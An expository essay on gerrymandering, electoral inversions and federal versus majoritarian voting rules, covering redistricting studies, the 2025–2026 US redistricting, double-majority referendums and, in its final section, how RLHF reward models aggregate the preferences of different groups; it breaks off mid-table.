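The 2*s* limit assumes that a mapmaker can put any voters in the same district. Most real districts have to be contiguous, so the possible maps depend on where people live.

A minority gains nothing from drawing the map if its support is spread perfectly evenly. A party with 40% in every neighbourhood also has 40% in every possible district, so it loses them all. *Big City vs. the Great Outdoors*, by Borodin, Lev and colleagues, proves that a party with at least half the votes can always draw districts that it wins, wherever its supporters live, if the map is fine enough. The proof uses a geometric theorem that an area containing two groups of people can be divided into convex pieces (shapes without dents), each holding an equal share of both groups. Every district then has the same party split as the whole state. Because the districts are convex, a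 ban on strange shapes would not prevent this.

Mapmakers have less freedom when the building blocks are large. On a grid of four equal squares split into two districts, a party may need 75% of the vote to be sure of winning both. On a ten-by-ten grid, 60% is always enough. If every square is its own district, only one map is possible.

Borodin and colleagues also simulated a state of 256 squares and 32 districts, with one party's voters clustered around a city. When the clustering was strong, either party could win only about two districts more than its proportional share by drawing the map, because it could mix the two parties' voters only near the edge of the city. For a party with 40% of the vote, that means a total of about 15 districts, compared with 25 under free grouping. The true maximum may be somewhat higher, because the search method didn't always find the best map.

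The rural party usually gained more from drawing the lines than the urban party did. In the United States, Democrats are concentrated in cities, so even neutral maps can waste many of their votes. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) uses simulated non-partisan maps to separate this effect from deliberate line-drawing. It estimates that with half the national vote in 2020, Democrats would have been about 10 seats short of a House majority. But Republicans' net advantage from deliberate line-drawing fell by two seats between the 2010 and 2020 redistricting rounds, as Democrats drew favourable maps in states such as Illinois.

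### Is a good gerrymander hard to find?

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began studying this question in 1992 with a problem called *control by partition of voters*. An organiser who knows every ballot splits the voters into two groups. Each group holds a first round, and then everybody votes in a final between the survivors. Maushagen and Rothe, in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups*, describe this as a model of gerrymandering, although real districts don't send their winners to a run-off.

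An organiser who chooses the groups can sometimes elect a candidate whom most voters rank last. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B, so four of the five rank C last. Suppose that candidates who tie for first place in a group are all eliminated. If the organiser puts C's only supporter in a group alone and the other four voters in a second group, A and B tie in the second group and are eliminated, so C wins the election.

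Under plurality voting, how hard it is to find such a split depends on the rule for ties. If ties eliminate the tied candidates, each group sends at most one candidate to the final, so a computer can quickly check the possibilities. If all tied candidates advance, there are many more combinations and the problem is *NP-complete*, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Geographic versions can be just as hard. In *Divide and Conquer*, Lewenberg, Lev and Rosenschein (2017) considered a planner who chooses which polling places to open. Voters must use the nearest open one, and those who share a polling place form a district. Deciding whether the planner can make a given party win enough districts is NP-complete. *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs* (2023) reports that one version of gerrymandering is NP-complete even when the neighbourhoods lie along a single line.

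*Gerrymandering* (2019) looks for the smallest change to existing districts that would make a chosen candidate win. This problem is also mostly intractable, and the paper concludes that district elections are quite robust against manipulators with limited computing power. That conclusion is too optimistic, because a party needs only a good map, not the best possible one, and simple methods can find good maps.

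Lewenberg and colleagues' method starts with every polling place open and closes them one at a time, each time choosing the closure that most helps the chosen party against its strongest rival. They tested it on Britain's 2015 election, treating each constituency as a single point. It found maps on which Labour, which had lost the election, won the most districts. It also found such maps for the Scottish National Party (SNP), whose voters all lived in Scotland, but not for the UK Independence Party, which had more than twice as many votes as the SNP, spread across the country.

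These maps are less realistic than they sound, because their districts could differ in population as much as American states do. In one of Labour's winning maps, though, the largest district had only 2⅔ times the population of the smallest.

US House districts must be almost equal in population, but simple methods work there too. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) tests *hill climbing*, in which a computer makes small changes to a map and favours those that help one party. Using North Carolina's votes in the 2016 presidential election, when the state had 13 House seats, it found one map with 11 safe Republican seats and another with 8 safe Democratic seats.

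Strict rules about district shape may reduce what a party can gain, but they can also make the best gerrymander easier to find, because they leave fewer maps to search. *Ranking with Partitioning* (2026) gives a fast method for finding it when the districts have to be rectangles in a hierarchy.

### The American redistricting of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their US House districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican-led states to redraw theirs early, and Democrats responded with maps of their own. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that federal courts cannot decide challenges to maps drawn for partisan gain, so they could not stop either party on that ground. In April 2026 the Court also weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected some districts with large minority populations.

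| State | Seats the new map was meant to gain | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 Republican | Part of Trump's campaign |
| Florida | 4 Republican | Part of Trump's campaign |
| Ohio | 2 Republican | The state constitution required a new map |
| North Carolina | 1 Republican | Part of Trump's campaign |
| Missouri | 1 Republican | Blocked for the 2026 election |
| Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee | 1 Republican each | Followed the April 2026 ruling |
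| California | 5 Democratic | A response to Texas, approved by voters |
| Utah | 1 Democratic | Followed a court ruling against the old map |

The targets come from *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme* (Bisognano, 2026), a memo from a Democratic group that fought the Republican maps. Without Missouri, the targets add up to 15 seats for Republicans and six for Democrats, a net Republican gain of nine.

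In November 2026 Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 US House seats, their highest total since 2008. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, reports that forecasters had rated nine of the districts redrawn for Republicans as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic, and that Republicans lost all nine. In Texas, where Republicans had hoped to gain five seats, Bisognano's early count showed them losing one.

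But comparing seats before and after the election mixes the effect of the maps with the effect of a large swing in votes. A better test applies the same votes to the old maps. Rakich (2026) made this comparison in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* and found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new lines helped them in Texas and Florida, while North Carolina's may have been a dummymander.

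A gain of several seats did not change control of the House in 2026, because Democrats had at least 39 more than the 218 they needed. A gain of that size could easily have changed control after the 2024 election, when Republicans won 220 seats and would have lost their majority with three fewer.

*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) applies the votes from past statewide elections to different maps of Ohio's 15 districts. In the 2018 election for governor, Democrats won 47.92% of the two-party vote. Those votes would give them four seats under the 2021 map, five under the 2022 map and three under the 2025 map. Computer-generated maps that follow non-partisan criteria typically give them five to eight, and most often seven. All these maps use the same voters in the same places, so where voters live can't explain why the 2025 map gives Democrats only three.

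The pattern extends beyond Ohio. In *Representation in District-Based Elections*, Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026) studied US House elections from 2002 to 2024. They found that maps drawn by legislatures under one party's control generally produced less proportional results than maps drawn by courts, non-partisan bodies or divided governments.

### Which rules are immune to regrouping?

Bervoets and Merlin looked for rules that give the same winner however a mapmaker groups the voters. In their model, groups can be of any size, and the overall result depends only on the groups' winners. They first assume that a group elects any candidate whom all its members support.

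Four voters are enough to show why few rules work with two candidates. Suppose two support D and two support R.

1. The mapmaker can form the units {D}, {D} and {R, R}, so D wins two units and R wins one.
2. The same voters can instead form {D, D}, {R} and {R}, so R wins two units and D wins one.
3. An immune rule must give the same national winner both times, so it can't depend on who won more units. Suppose the winner is D.
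4. D must then win whenever both candidates carry at least one unit. A single D voter in a separate unit can therefore defeat everyone else.

If R is the national winner in step 3, a single R voter has this power instead. The only way to avoid this is to elect the same candidate whatever the votes. With more than two candidates, either the votes never matter or every voter can overturn at least one unanimous vote. These rules resemble the veto rules that Chambers found under different assumptions.

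Bervoets and Merlin then weakened their assumption, requiring only that a unit with one voter elect that voter's choice. With two candidates, this allows one more kind of rule, the *parity rule*. D wins a unit by getting an odd number of votes there, and wins the country by winning an odd number of units. Five of Miller's nine voters chose D. In the first grouping, D has 1, 1 and 3 votes, so D wins three units and the election. In the second, D has 2, 2 and 1 votes, so D wins one unit and again the election. Regrouping cannot change the winner because the number of units where D has an odd number of votes is odd exactly when D's overall total is odd. But the rule is absurd, because D would lose after gaining a sixth vote.

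The four-voter argument depends on units of different sizes. Bervoets and Merlin's result for two candidates also holds when every unit has exactly two voters. They don't prove it for larger units of equal size, but they conjecture that it still holds. Under majority rule, at least, redrawing can change the result even with larger equal units, as in Miller's example of three equal districts.

Letting groups report more than a winner doesn't necessarily stop redrawing from changing the result. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) considers rules under which each group reports a complete ranking, which then counts once for each member. With four or more options, no rule immune to redrawing can treat all voters and all options alike and also respect unanimous preferences. Mori proves a similar result for reports that also show how strongly the group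 prefers one option to another.

Suppose one person prefers X, one prefers Y and a third is indifferent, so a pooled count is tied. If the indifferent person shares a unit with X's supporter, that unit prefers X and its report counts for two people, so X wins by two to one. Having each unit report its actual totals would avoid this, but that amounts to a pooled count.

Because a parliament has many seats to share, it can also prevent gerrymandering by changing how it allocates them. Aybas and colleagues study a family of rules ranging from winner-take-all districts to proportional representation, and only the proportional rule is immune to gerrymandering. It gives each party seats in proportion to its statewide vote, then assigns those seats to the districts where the party is strongest.

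The drawback of the proportional rule is that some districts get a representative from the party that lost there. In 2016, Republicans won 53.3% of North Carolina's House vote and 10 of its 13 seats. Under the proportional rule they would have won seven, so Democrats would have represented three districts that voted Republican. Rules between the two extremes would change the party holding fewer seats, but a mapmaker could still gain from redrawing the lines.

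### State and national borders

State and national borders can also give victory to the side with fewer total votes, but a party can't redraw them after every election. In the United States, forming a new state from part of an existing one requires the consent of that state's legislature and of Congress. Any advantage a party gets from state borders therefore shifts as voters move or change their minds, as it has in the Electoral College.

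Old borders were not always drawn neutrally, however. When Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states in 1889, its mostly Republican voters got four senators instead of two.

Even when borders stay fixed, voters can change units. Bervoets and Merlin note that American students can often choose between voting in their home state and voting where they study. *Vote swapping* has a similar effect without anybody moving. In 2000, some supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader proposed trading votes with people in other states. A Nader supporter in a close state could vote for Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Each candidate's national total would stay the same, but Gore might win another state.

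Splitting or merging countries can change a result too. Suppose three countries have one vote each. The largest has 100 people, 60 of whom support X. The other two have 10 people each, and four in each support X. Overall, 68 of the 120 people (57%) support X, but X loses by two countries to one. If the large country splits into three, each with a majority for X, then X wins by three countries to two. If the two small countries merge instead, the result is a tie.

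How the large country divides also matters. Suppose 34 of X's supporters form one new country, and the other 26 are split evenly between two countries of 33 people. X then wins only the first and loses by four countries to one. Weighting each country by its population would not fix this, because X would still go from winning with 100 of the 120 votes before the division to losing with 34 after it. The same problem can arise wherever somebody sorts people into groups before counting, including in data used to train AI systems.

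## Is it a defect or a fair federal choice when units overrule the pooled majority?

Australia's states have blocked five constitutional amendments that most voters supported, although nobody drew the state borders to win a referendum. In 1977, 62% of voters approved holding elections for both houses of parliament on the same day. The amendment failed because it won a majority in only three of the six states and needed four. Majoritarians regard such a result as a defect, while federalists think the states were entitled to refuse.

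### The majoritarian case

The case for the pooled count rests mainly on the premises that everyone should have an equal say and that neither option should have an advantage before voting starts. By May's theorem, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies these premises and two less controversial ones.

The losers in an inversion would have won with the same number of votes if some of them had lived elsewhere. Majoritarians think that where people live should not change how their votes count in a decision that binds everyone.

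Beisbart and Bovens think overriding a majority raises a question of legitimacy, and that overriding a larger majority is worse. By that standard, the 2016 presidential election was more than five times as bad as the 2000 election. A stricter majoritarian might call them equally bad, because the candidate with fewer popular votes won the presidency both times.

A voting system can give every voter an equal say and still produce inversions. In Miller's three equal districts, every voter has the same role, and Bartholdi and colleagues accept this as a form of equal treatment. To rule out inversions, majoritarians need the stronger premise that only the number of supporters may matter, however they are grouped. Someone who values districts can reject that premise without thinking that anybody deserves extra votes.

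Anscombe's 1976 essay shows that majority rule may fail to give most people what they want, although it is commonly defended on that ground. This can happen because the majority on each issue is a different set of people, not a lasting group whose will the decisions fulfil.

Majoritarians can reply that separate votes still satisfy the most wishes in total. In the five-voter example, people got their way in nine of 15 cases, and reversing every decision would have reduced that to six. But this is a count of satisfied wishes, not satisfied people, and it raises the question of how strong each wish is. The puzzle disappears when units overrule the pooled majority on a single yes-or-no question, because the larger group of voters is the one that loses.

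### The federal case

A union may contain several peoples, each of which joined on the understanding that it would decide as a unit. In 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Danes made up less than 2% of the population of the countries involved, but their vote held up the treaty until Denmark obtained exemptions and voted again. If the Danes are a separate people, their vote did not overrule a European majority, because there was no single European electorate.

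Australia is arguably a union of this kind, since its six colonies voted separately on whether to form it. The argument is weaker for the United States, where most states began as territories that Congress organised. Today's voters never agreed to act as units, even where the founders did.

Counting by unit can also protect territorial minorities. If one region has 60% of the population and votes together, it can win every pooled vote, and people elsewhere may see little reason to stay in the union. When each region has one vote, the large region needs allies. But this doesn't protect minorities that are too spread out to control a unit, such as a group that makes up 10% of the population in every region.

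Some federalists argue that a winner should have support across the whole country. Winner-take-all units are a poor way to ensure this. A candidate can win the US presidency by carrying only the 12 largest states, and Lincoln won with almost no votes in the slave states. Nigeria's constitution requires broad support directly. To win in the first round, a presidential candidate needs the most votes nationwide and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. This rule can stop a regional candidate from winning in the first round, but it never lets a candidate win that round with fewer votes than a rival.

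Another argument is that the result is fair because the candidates knew the rules and campaigned accordingly. A different rule would have changed their campaigns and perhaps the vote totals. This is a good answer to a losing candidate who wants to overturn a result, but it doesn't show that the rule is good, because it would apply just as well to a rule that gave landowners two votes.

Apart from fair play, these arguments do little to defend inversions among ordinary districts. British constituencies are not peoples and never agreed to form a union, and official commissions regularly redraw them. Labour's defeat in 1951, when it had the most votes, therefore can't be defended as the result of a federal bargain. Defenders of districts usually say that voters should have a local representative, and they accept inversions as a side effect. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but it still treats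 inversions as a drawback.

### Double-majority referendums

Switzerland and Australia give their units a veto on purpose. In both countries, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of all voters and a majority of the states or cantons. The Australian Electoral Commission lists 45 proposed amendments from 1906 to 2023. Eight passed, 32 failed to win a national majority, and five won a national majority but not a majority of states. The table shows those five amendments and two Swiss cases from the Swissvotes database.

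| Proposal | National Yes vote | Units in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Australia 1937, federal power over aviation | 53.56% | 2 of 6 |
| Australia 1946, marketing of farm products | 50.57% | 3 of 6 |
| Australia 1946, industrial employment | 50.30% | 3 of 6 |
| Australia 1977, simultaneous elections | 62.22% | 3 of 6 |
| Australia 1984, terms of senators | 50.64% | 2 of 6 |
| Switzerland 2013, family policy | 54.4% | 10 of 23 |
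| Switzerland 2020, responsible business | 50.7% | 8.5 of 23 |

The half vote arises because six Swiss cantons have half a vote each. The 2020 proposal would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. It was only the second citizens' initiative to win a majority of voters but not a majority of the cantons.

The cantonal count gives some voters far more weight than others. In 2020 there were 4,943 votes in Appenzell Innerrhoden, which has half a cantonal vote, and 213,130 in Vaud, which has a whole one, according to the Bundesamt für Statistik, the Swiss statistics office. A ballot in Appenzell Innerrhoden therefore carried about 22 times as much weight as one in Vaud.

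These extra votes helped people in small cantons at the expense of French- and Italian-speaking regions, which are minorities in a mostly German-speaking country. Swissvotes reports that the French-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino clearly supported the 2013 family policy article, while the small cantons of central Switzerland clearly rejected it. In 2020, Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel, Jura and Ticino voted Yes and lost.

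Australia's record offers better evidence for the federal side. In 1974 the government proposed to let amendments pass with a national majority and majorities in half the states. Three of the five blocked proposals would have passed under that rule, the two from 1946 and the one from 1977. Only 48% of voters supported the change. The proposal would also have let people in the territories vote in referendums, but that was probably not why it failed, because 78% approved a separate amendment on the territories three years later. Most voters therefore seem to have chosen not to weaken the states' veto.

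The argument from fair play is weaker when people are still choosing the rule. Switzerland requires a cantonal majority for constitutional amendments but not for ordinary laws or some treaties. Meier's *Bilaterale-III-Befürworter liegen leicht vorne* reports a June 2026 Swiss poll in which 46% of respondents supported a package of treaties with the EU and 40% opposed it, while opinion was divided on whether to require a cantonal majority. Anyone who can guess how the cantons will vote has a reason to choose the rule that favours their own side.

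### Blocking a change or choosing a president

A double-majority rule openly gives No an advantage, because it can only block a change. The states can't force an amendment on a country that rejects it, and in Australia no amendment that failed nationally has ever won a majority of states.

A presidential election has no status quo to fall back on. If a candidate had to win both the national popular vote and the Electoral College, nobody would have won in 2000 or 2016, and the country would still have needed a president. The current system avoids this deadlock by counting only electoral votes, but it also lets the side with fewer popular votes choose who governs. The need for caution in changing a constitution doesn't justify that result.

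Majoritarians can object to the veto too, since keeping an old law also affects people. If the aim is only to make change harder, a higher threshold in the pooled count would do that without giving anyone extra weight. Under a 60% threshold, the Australian proposal of 1977 would have passed and the other six in the table would have failed. Anyone who prefers a double majority to such a threshold needs one of the federal arguments.

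*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) works out when a higher threshold makes people better off overall. If opponents of a change care about it γ times as much as supporters do, on average, the change should need γ/(γ + 1) of the vote. That is half if both sides care equally and two-thirds if opponents care twice as much. By this standard, blocking the 1977 proposal was right only if its opponents cared at least 1.65 times as much as its supporters. For the Swiss proposal of 2020, 1.03 times would have been enough.

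### How much weight should a unit have?

Barberà and Jackson's main result is about bodies such as the Council of the European Union, in which a single minister votes for each country. The other members learn only which side a country is on, not whether 51% or 90% of its people agree. Barberà and Jackson look for the voting weights that maximize the whole population's expected welfare.

They find that a country's weight should equal the net support its vote is expected to represent. Suppose that when a country votes Yes, 62% of its people typically favour Yes and 38% favour No. The expected net support is then 24% of its population. If its people care more strongly than people elsewhere, its weight rises in proportion.

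In one example, three countries have one, one and three voters, all of whom choose by coin toss, so there are 32 equally likely sets of votes. The majority's expected surplus over the minority is 1, 1 and 1.5 votes respectively. If these surpluses are used as the countries' weights, any two countries can win, whereas weights in proportion to population would let the largest country decide alone.

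| Rule | Sets of votes that give an inversion | Average number of satisfied voters minus dissatisfied voters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 1 and 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Weights 1, 1 and 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Pooled count | 0 | 1.875 |

Even the best weights allow two inversions, in which the two one-voter countries outvote a unanimous country of three. Accepting them is reasonable if countries can report only a winner, because no other weights would do better. The argument also assumes that opinions in one country are independent of those in the others. It does not justify inversions where officials already know everyone's vote, as they do after a referendum or a presidential election, unless some people care more than others. Barberà and Jackson note that a union with a single district, which is a pooled count, is the most efficient.

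Differences in how much people care can justify an inversion even when the totals are known. Suppose a country of 100 people prefers X by 60 to 40, a country of 10 prefers Y by 8 to 2, and each person in the small country has five times as much to gain or lose. X leads by 62 to 48 overall. But if votes are weighted by these stakes, the large country's 20 extra votes for X count as 20 and the small country's 6 extra votes for Y count as 6 × 5 = 30, so Y does more good.

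The best weights also depend on how opinions vary within countries. Barberà and Jackson divide each population into blocks of like-minded people. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more blocks, whose disagreements partly cancel out, so weights should grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, weights should be proportional to population. The voting weights in the EU's Nice Treaty of 2000 were closer to the square-root pattern. With blocks of a million people, the model explains 96% of the variation in them, compared with 81% for population alone.

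Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, shows that the square-root rule holds if people vote independently, but not if they share a lean that changes from one vote to the next. Grimmett concludes that choosing the weights takes political judgement as well as mathematics.

Maximising total welfare doesn't necessarily protect small units. If the three countries have one, one and seven voters, the best weights are 1, 1 and about 2.2, so the largest country decides every vote. Federalists who want to protect small peoples therefore can't rely on this argument.

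### The winner-take-all dilemma

Units can have their own weight without casting it as a block. A state could divide its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote. In *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) explain why states don't do this, and why they might all be better off if they did.

Suppose 60% of a state's voters prefer X to Y. Moving one of the state's electoral votes from Y to X can only help X, and most of the state's voters gain if X wins. Whatever the other states do, its voters therefore do best on average if X gets all of its electoral votes. Every state has the same incentive, but if they all act on it, the final count is the same whether X wins a state with 51% or 95% of its vote.

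Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state's best individual choice leaves every state worse off. As long as no state has half the total weight, some other set of rules would give the voters of every state a better average chance of getting the winner they want. The proof holds even if states lean towards one party and their votes move together.

One of their examples has only three states: Florida and New York, with 29 electoral votes each, and Wyoming, with three. Each state's vote share is random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The table shows the chance that a voter's preferred candidate wins.

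| Rule in all three states | Florida | New York | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Electoral votes split in proportion to ballots | 66.6% | 66.6% | 51.7% |
| States' percentages averaged, with equal weight for each state | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

If Florida alone split its votes, the chance that a Florida voter's preferred candidate wins the election would fall from 62.5% to about 52%, while a New York voter's chance would rise to about 74%. New York's winner would then almost always win the election. So Florida has good reason not to split its votes first. Colorado's voters faced this choice in 2004, and only 34% of them supported a proposal to split the state's electoral votes.

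Wyoming's voters do better under winner-take-all than under a proportional split, and under a national popular vote their chance of getting the result they want would be barely above 50%. Small states may therefore be right to oppose both reforms. But averaging the states' vote percentages is better than winner-take-all for all three states compared, and it gives Wyoming as much influence as Florida. Federalists can therefore protect small states without winner-take-all, though the candidate with fewer votes nationwide could still win because states with different populations would count equally.

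With enough states, the conflict between small and large states can disappear. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that if opinions in different states are independent and neither side has an overall advantage, a proportional split is then better for every state than any other rule that all states share. Their simulations with the actual electoral votes of the 50 states and Washington DC give the same result. The loss from winner-take-all depends on *r*, the correlation that also determines how often inversions occur among many equal units. When *r* is √3/2, as in the uniform model, winner-take-all gives voters only about 87% of the advantage over a coin toss that a proportional split would give them.

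These results assume that everybody votes. Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, tested turnout in an experiment with three groups, one of people and two run by computer. Participants earned 1,000 points if their candidate won and lost a random number of points, up to 200, if they voted. Supporters of the group's more popular candidate voted more often than the theory predicted, and supporters of the other candidate voted less often. Both effects were stronger when groups split their weight proportionally, which made the benefits more unequal than predicted. A real proportional system might therefore do less for local minorities than the model suggests.

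The dilemma also weakens the argument that the states have agreed to the current system. Nearly every American state uses winner-take-all, but each would have reason to keep it even if all preferred a different system. They would have to change together, which is what the National Popular Vote compact tries to arrange.

### Should people with more at stake have more votes?

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, so equal votes are right only when stakes are equal. This would explain why foreigners don't vote on a town's parking rules, and why a permanent minority may deserve extra influence over decisions that affect it most.

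In the two-country example, the principle would give everyone in the small country five votes. Y would win by 80 to 70, although most people prefer X. But the extra votes belong to people, not to the country. The two supporters of X in the small country also get five votes each, so the principle doesn't support winner-take-all.

The argument from unequal stakes also fits poorly with fixed weights. People in a fishing region may have more at stake in fishing policy, but that doesn't give them a larger stake in who becomes president. Stakes that vary by issue are a better argument for letting regions decide some matters themselves than for giving small regions extra weight on everything.

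Thomas Christiano defends equal votes in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that people who live under the same laws have roughly equal stakes in those laws taken together, even if they care more about some than others. They also disagree about whose interests matter most, and giving some people extra votes would mean taking a side. Equal votes let everyone see that the system treats them as equals. This argument is strongest within a single country and weaker in a loose union, where the members share only some laws and may have very different stakes in them.

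Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that democracy matters because it keeps some people from standing above others, and that unequal influence over shared decisions threatens this. On this view, extra votes could be objectionable even if they led to better decisions.

### Where the two sides still differ

The deepest disagreement is about whether a people has claims of its own. If the Danes as a people have a right to decide whether to join a union, then voters elsewhere wrong them by outvoting them, however large the majority. If only individuals have claims, units matter only if they help individuals, and federalists have to show that they do. The Swiss votes of 2013 and 2020 suggest that units may help the wrong minorities.

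People who agree that only individuals count can still disagree about what equality requires. Some are satisfied if everyone has the same role in the system, which equal districts provide, while others insist that the side with more votes overall must win. They may also disagree about whether a change should need more support than the status quo, and whether anyone can judge people's stakes fairly enough to give them different numbers of votes.

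Winner-take-all has the weakest defence of these arrangements, because none of the federal premises requires it. Someone could believe that Wyoming deserves as much weight as Florida and still want each state's result to reflect how its voters were divided.

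## What changes when AI preference training optimises for groups instead of pooled people?

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences must combine the views of people who disagree, so their training methods contain a voting rule even if nobody chose one. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), counts everyone's preferences together. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure.

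1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after step 1.

The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into probabilities. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person picks A is

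1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

A wins 73% of the time with a lead of one point and 95% of the time with a lead of three. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If 76% of people pick A, the gap that fits best is the *log-odds*, ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15.

Developers fit the scores by minimising a *loss*. For each comparison, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person picked. The loss is the average of these values.

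### Every comparison goes into one pool

This loss takes no account of who made each comparison. Suppose group *g* made *N*_g of the *N* comparisons, and *L*_g(*r*) is the average loss on that group's data alone. The standard loss is then

*L*(*r*) = Σ (*N*_g/*N*) × *L*_g(*r*),

so each group counts in proportion to its data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model reproduces the groups' preferences averaged with these weights. With only two answers, the one that people picked more often gets the higher score, as in a majority vote. But the votes are comparisons, not people. If members of one group make ten comparisons each and members of another make one, the first group has ten times as much influence per person.

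To test what happens to a minority, Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained one reward model on both, and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Majority to minority | Correct predictions for the majority | Correct predictions for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
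| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

Weighting data sources by how much data they supply may not be best for the population either. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), pooled training stops where the sources' effects on total welfare are zero only on average. With the best weights, each source's effect would be zero, so no small change in the weights could raise total welfare.

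### Borda scores and hidden differences

With more than two answers, pooled training amounts to a Borda count if the data is unlimited and every pair of answers comes up equally often, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The fitted scores then rank answers by their average win rate against all rivals. The Borda count is consistent, meaning that an answer that wins in each of two separate groups also wins when they are pooled, but it can pass over a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every rival head-to-head.

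The proof covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. The users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including the information gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

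Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method of turning comparisons into scores can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. They add that people may gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit pooling can lose. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes choices follow values more reliably.

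Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and there are many possible answers. About 20% of people value answer A at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly, so it's impossible to tell from the data which answer is A, even though A is worth about 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08.

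Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For pooled RLHF, the guarantee they prove is the square of this number, about 6.4. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which chooses answers by a version of the maximal lottery, achieves the minimum.

The penalty in step 3 can make pooled RLHF much worse. Suppose most comparisons are between either A or B and a third answer, C, which the original model almost never gives. The penalty keeps C rare, so the choice is effectively between A and B, but their scores mostly reflect how they did against C. A tiny minority that loves B can raise B's score above A's even if A is far better on average. The distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit even when β is fixed. Nash learning avoids this problem,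 but it still pools everyone's comparisons.

### Group-wise objectives

A *group-wise objective* is a training goal that developers compute for each group before combining the results. The main versions for *K* groups are:

| Objective | What training does |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight loss | Minimises (1/*K*) Σ *L*_g(*r*) |
| Average group reward | Fits a separate reward *r*_g to each group, then maximises (1/*K*) Σ *r*_g |
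| Worst-off group's reward | Fits a separate reward *r*_g to each group, then maximises the smallest of the groups' average rewards |
| Worst-off group's loss | Minimises the largest of the *L*_g |

The equal-weight loss corrects only for differences in how much data each group supplies. If every group supplies the same number of comparisons, this loss is identical to the pooled loss.

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the worst-off group's reward. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to do better for that group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the worst-off group's loss, without fitting a separate reward model. Their algorithm raises the weight of groups whose losses have been high. It also adds the group's identity to the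 prompt, so the model can learn to give different answers to different groups.

### Three groups, two answers

These objectives can lead to different answers even when the groups are the same size and supply the same amount of data. Suppose 76% of people in each of two groups prefer answer X to answer Y, and 1% of people in a third group do.

| | Share preferring X | Fitted reward for X minus reward for Y |
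|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 76% | 1.15 |
| Group 2 | 76% | 1.15 |
| Group 3 | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | 51% | −0.76 |

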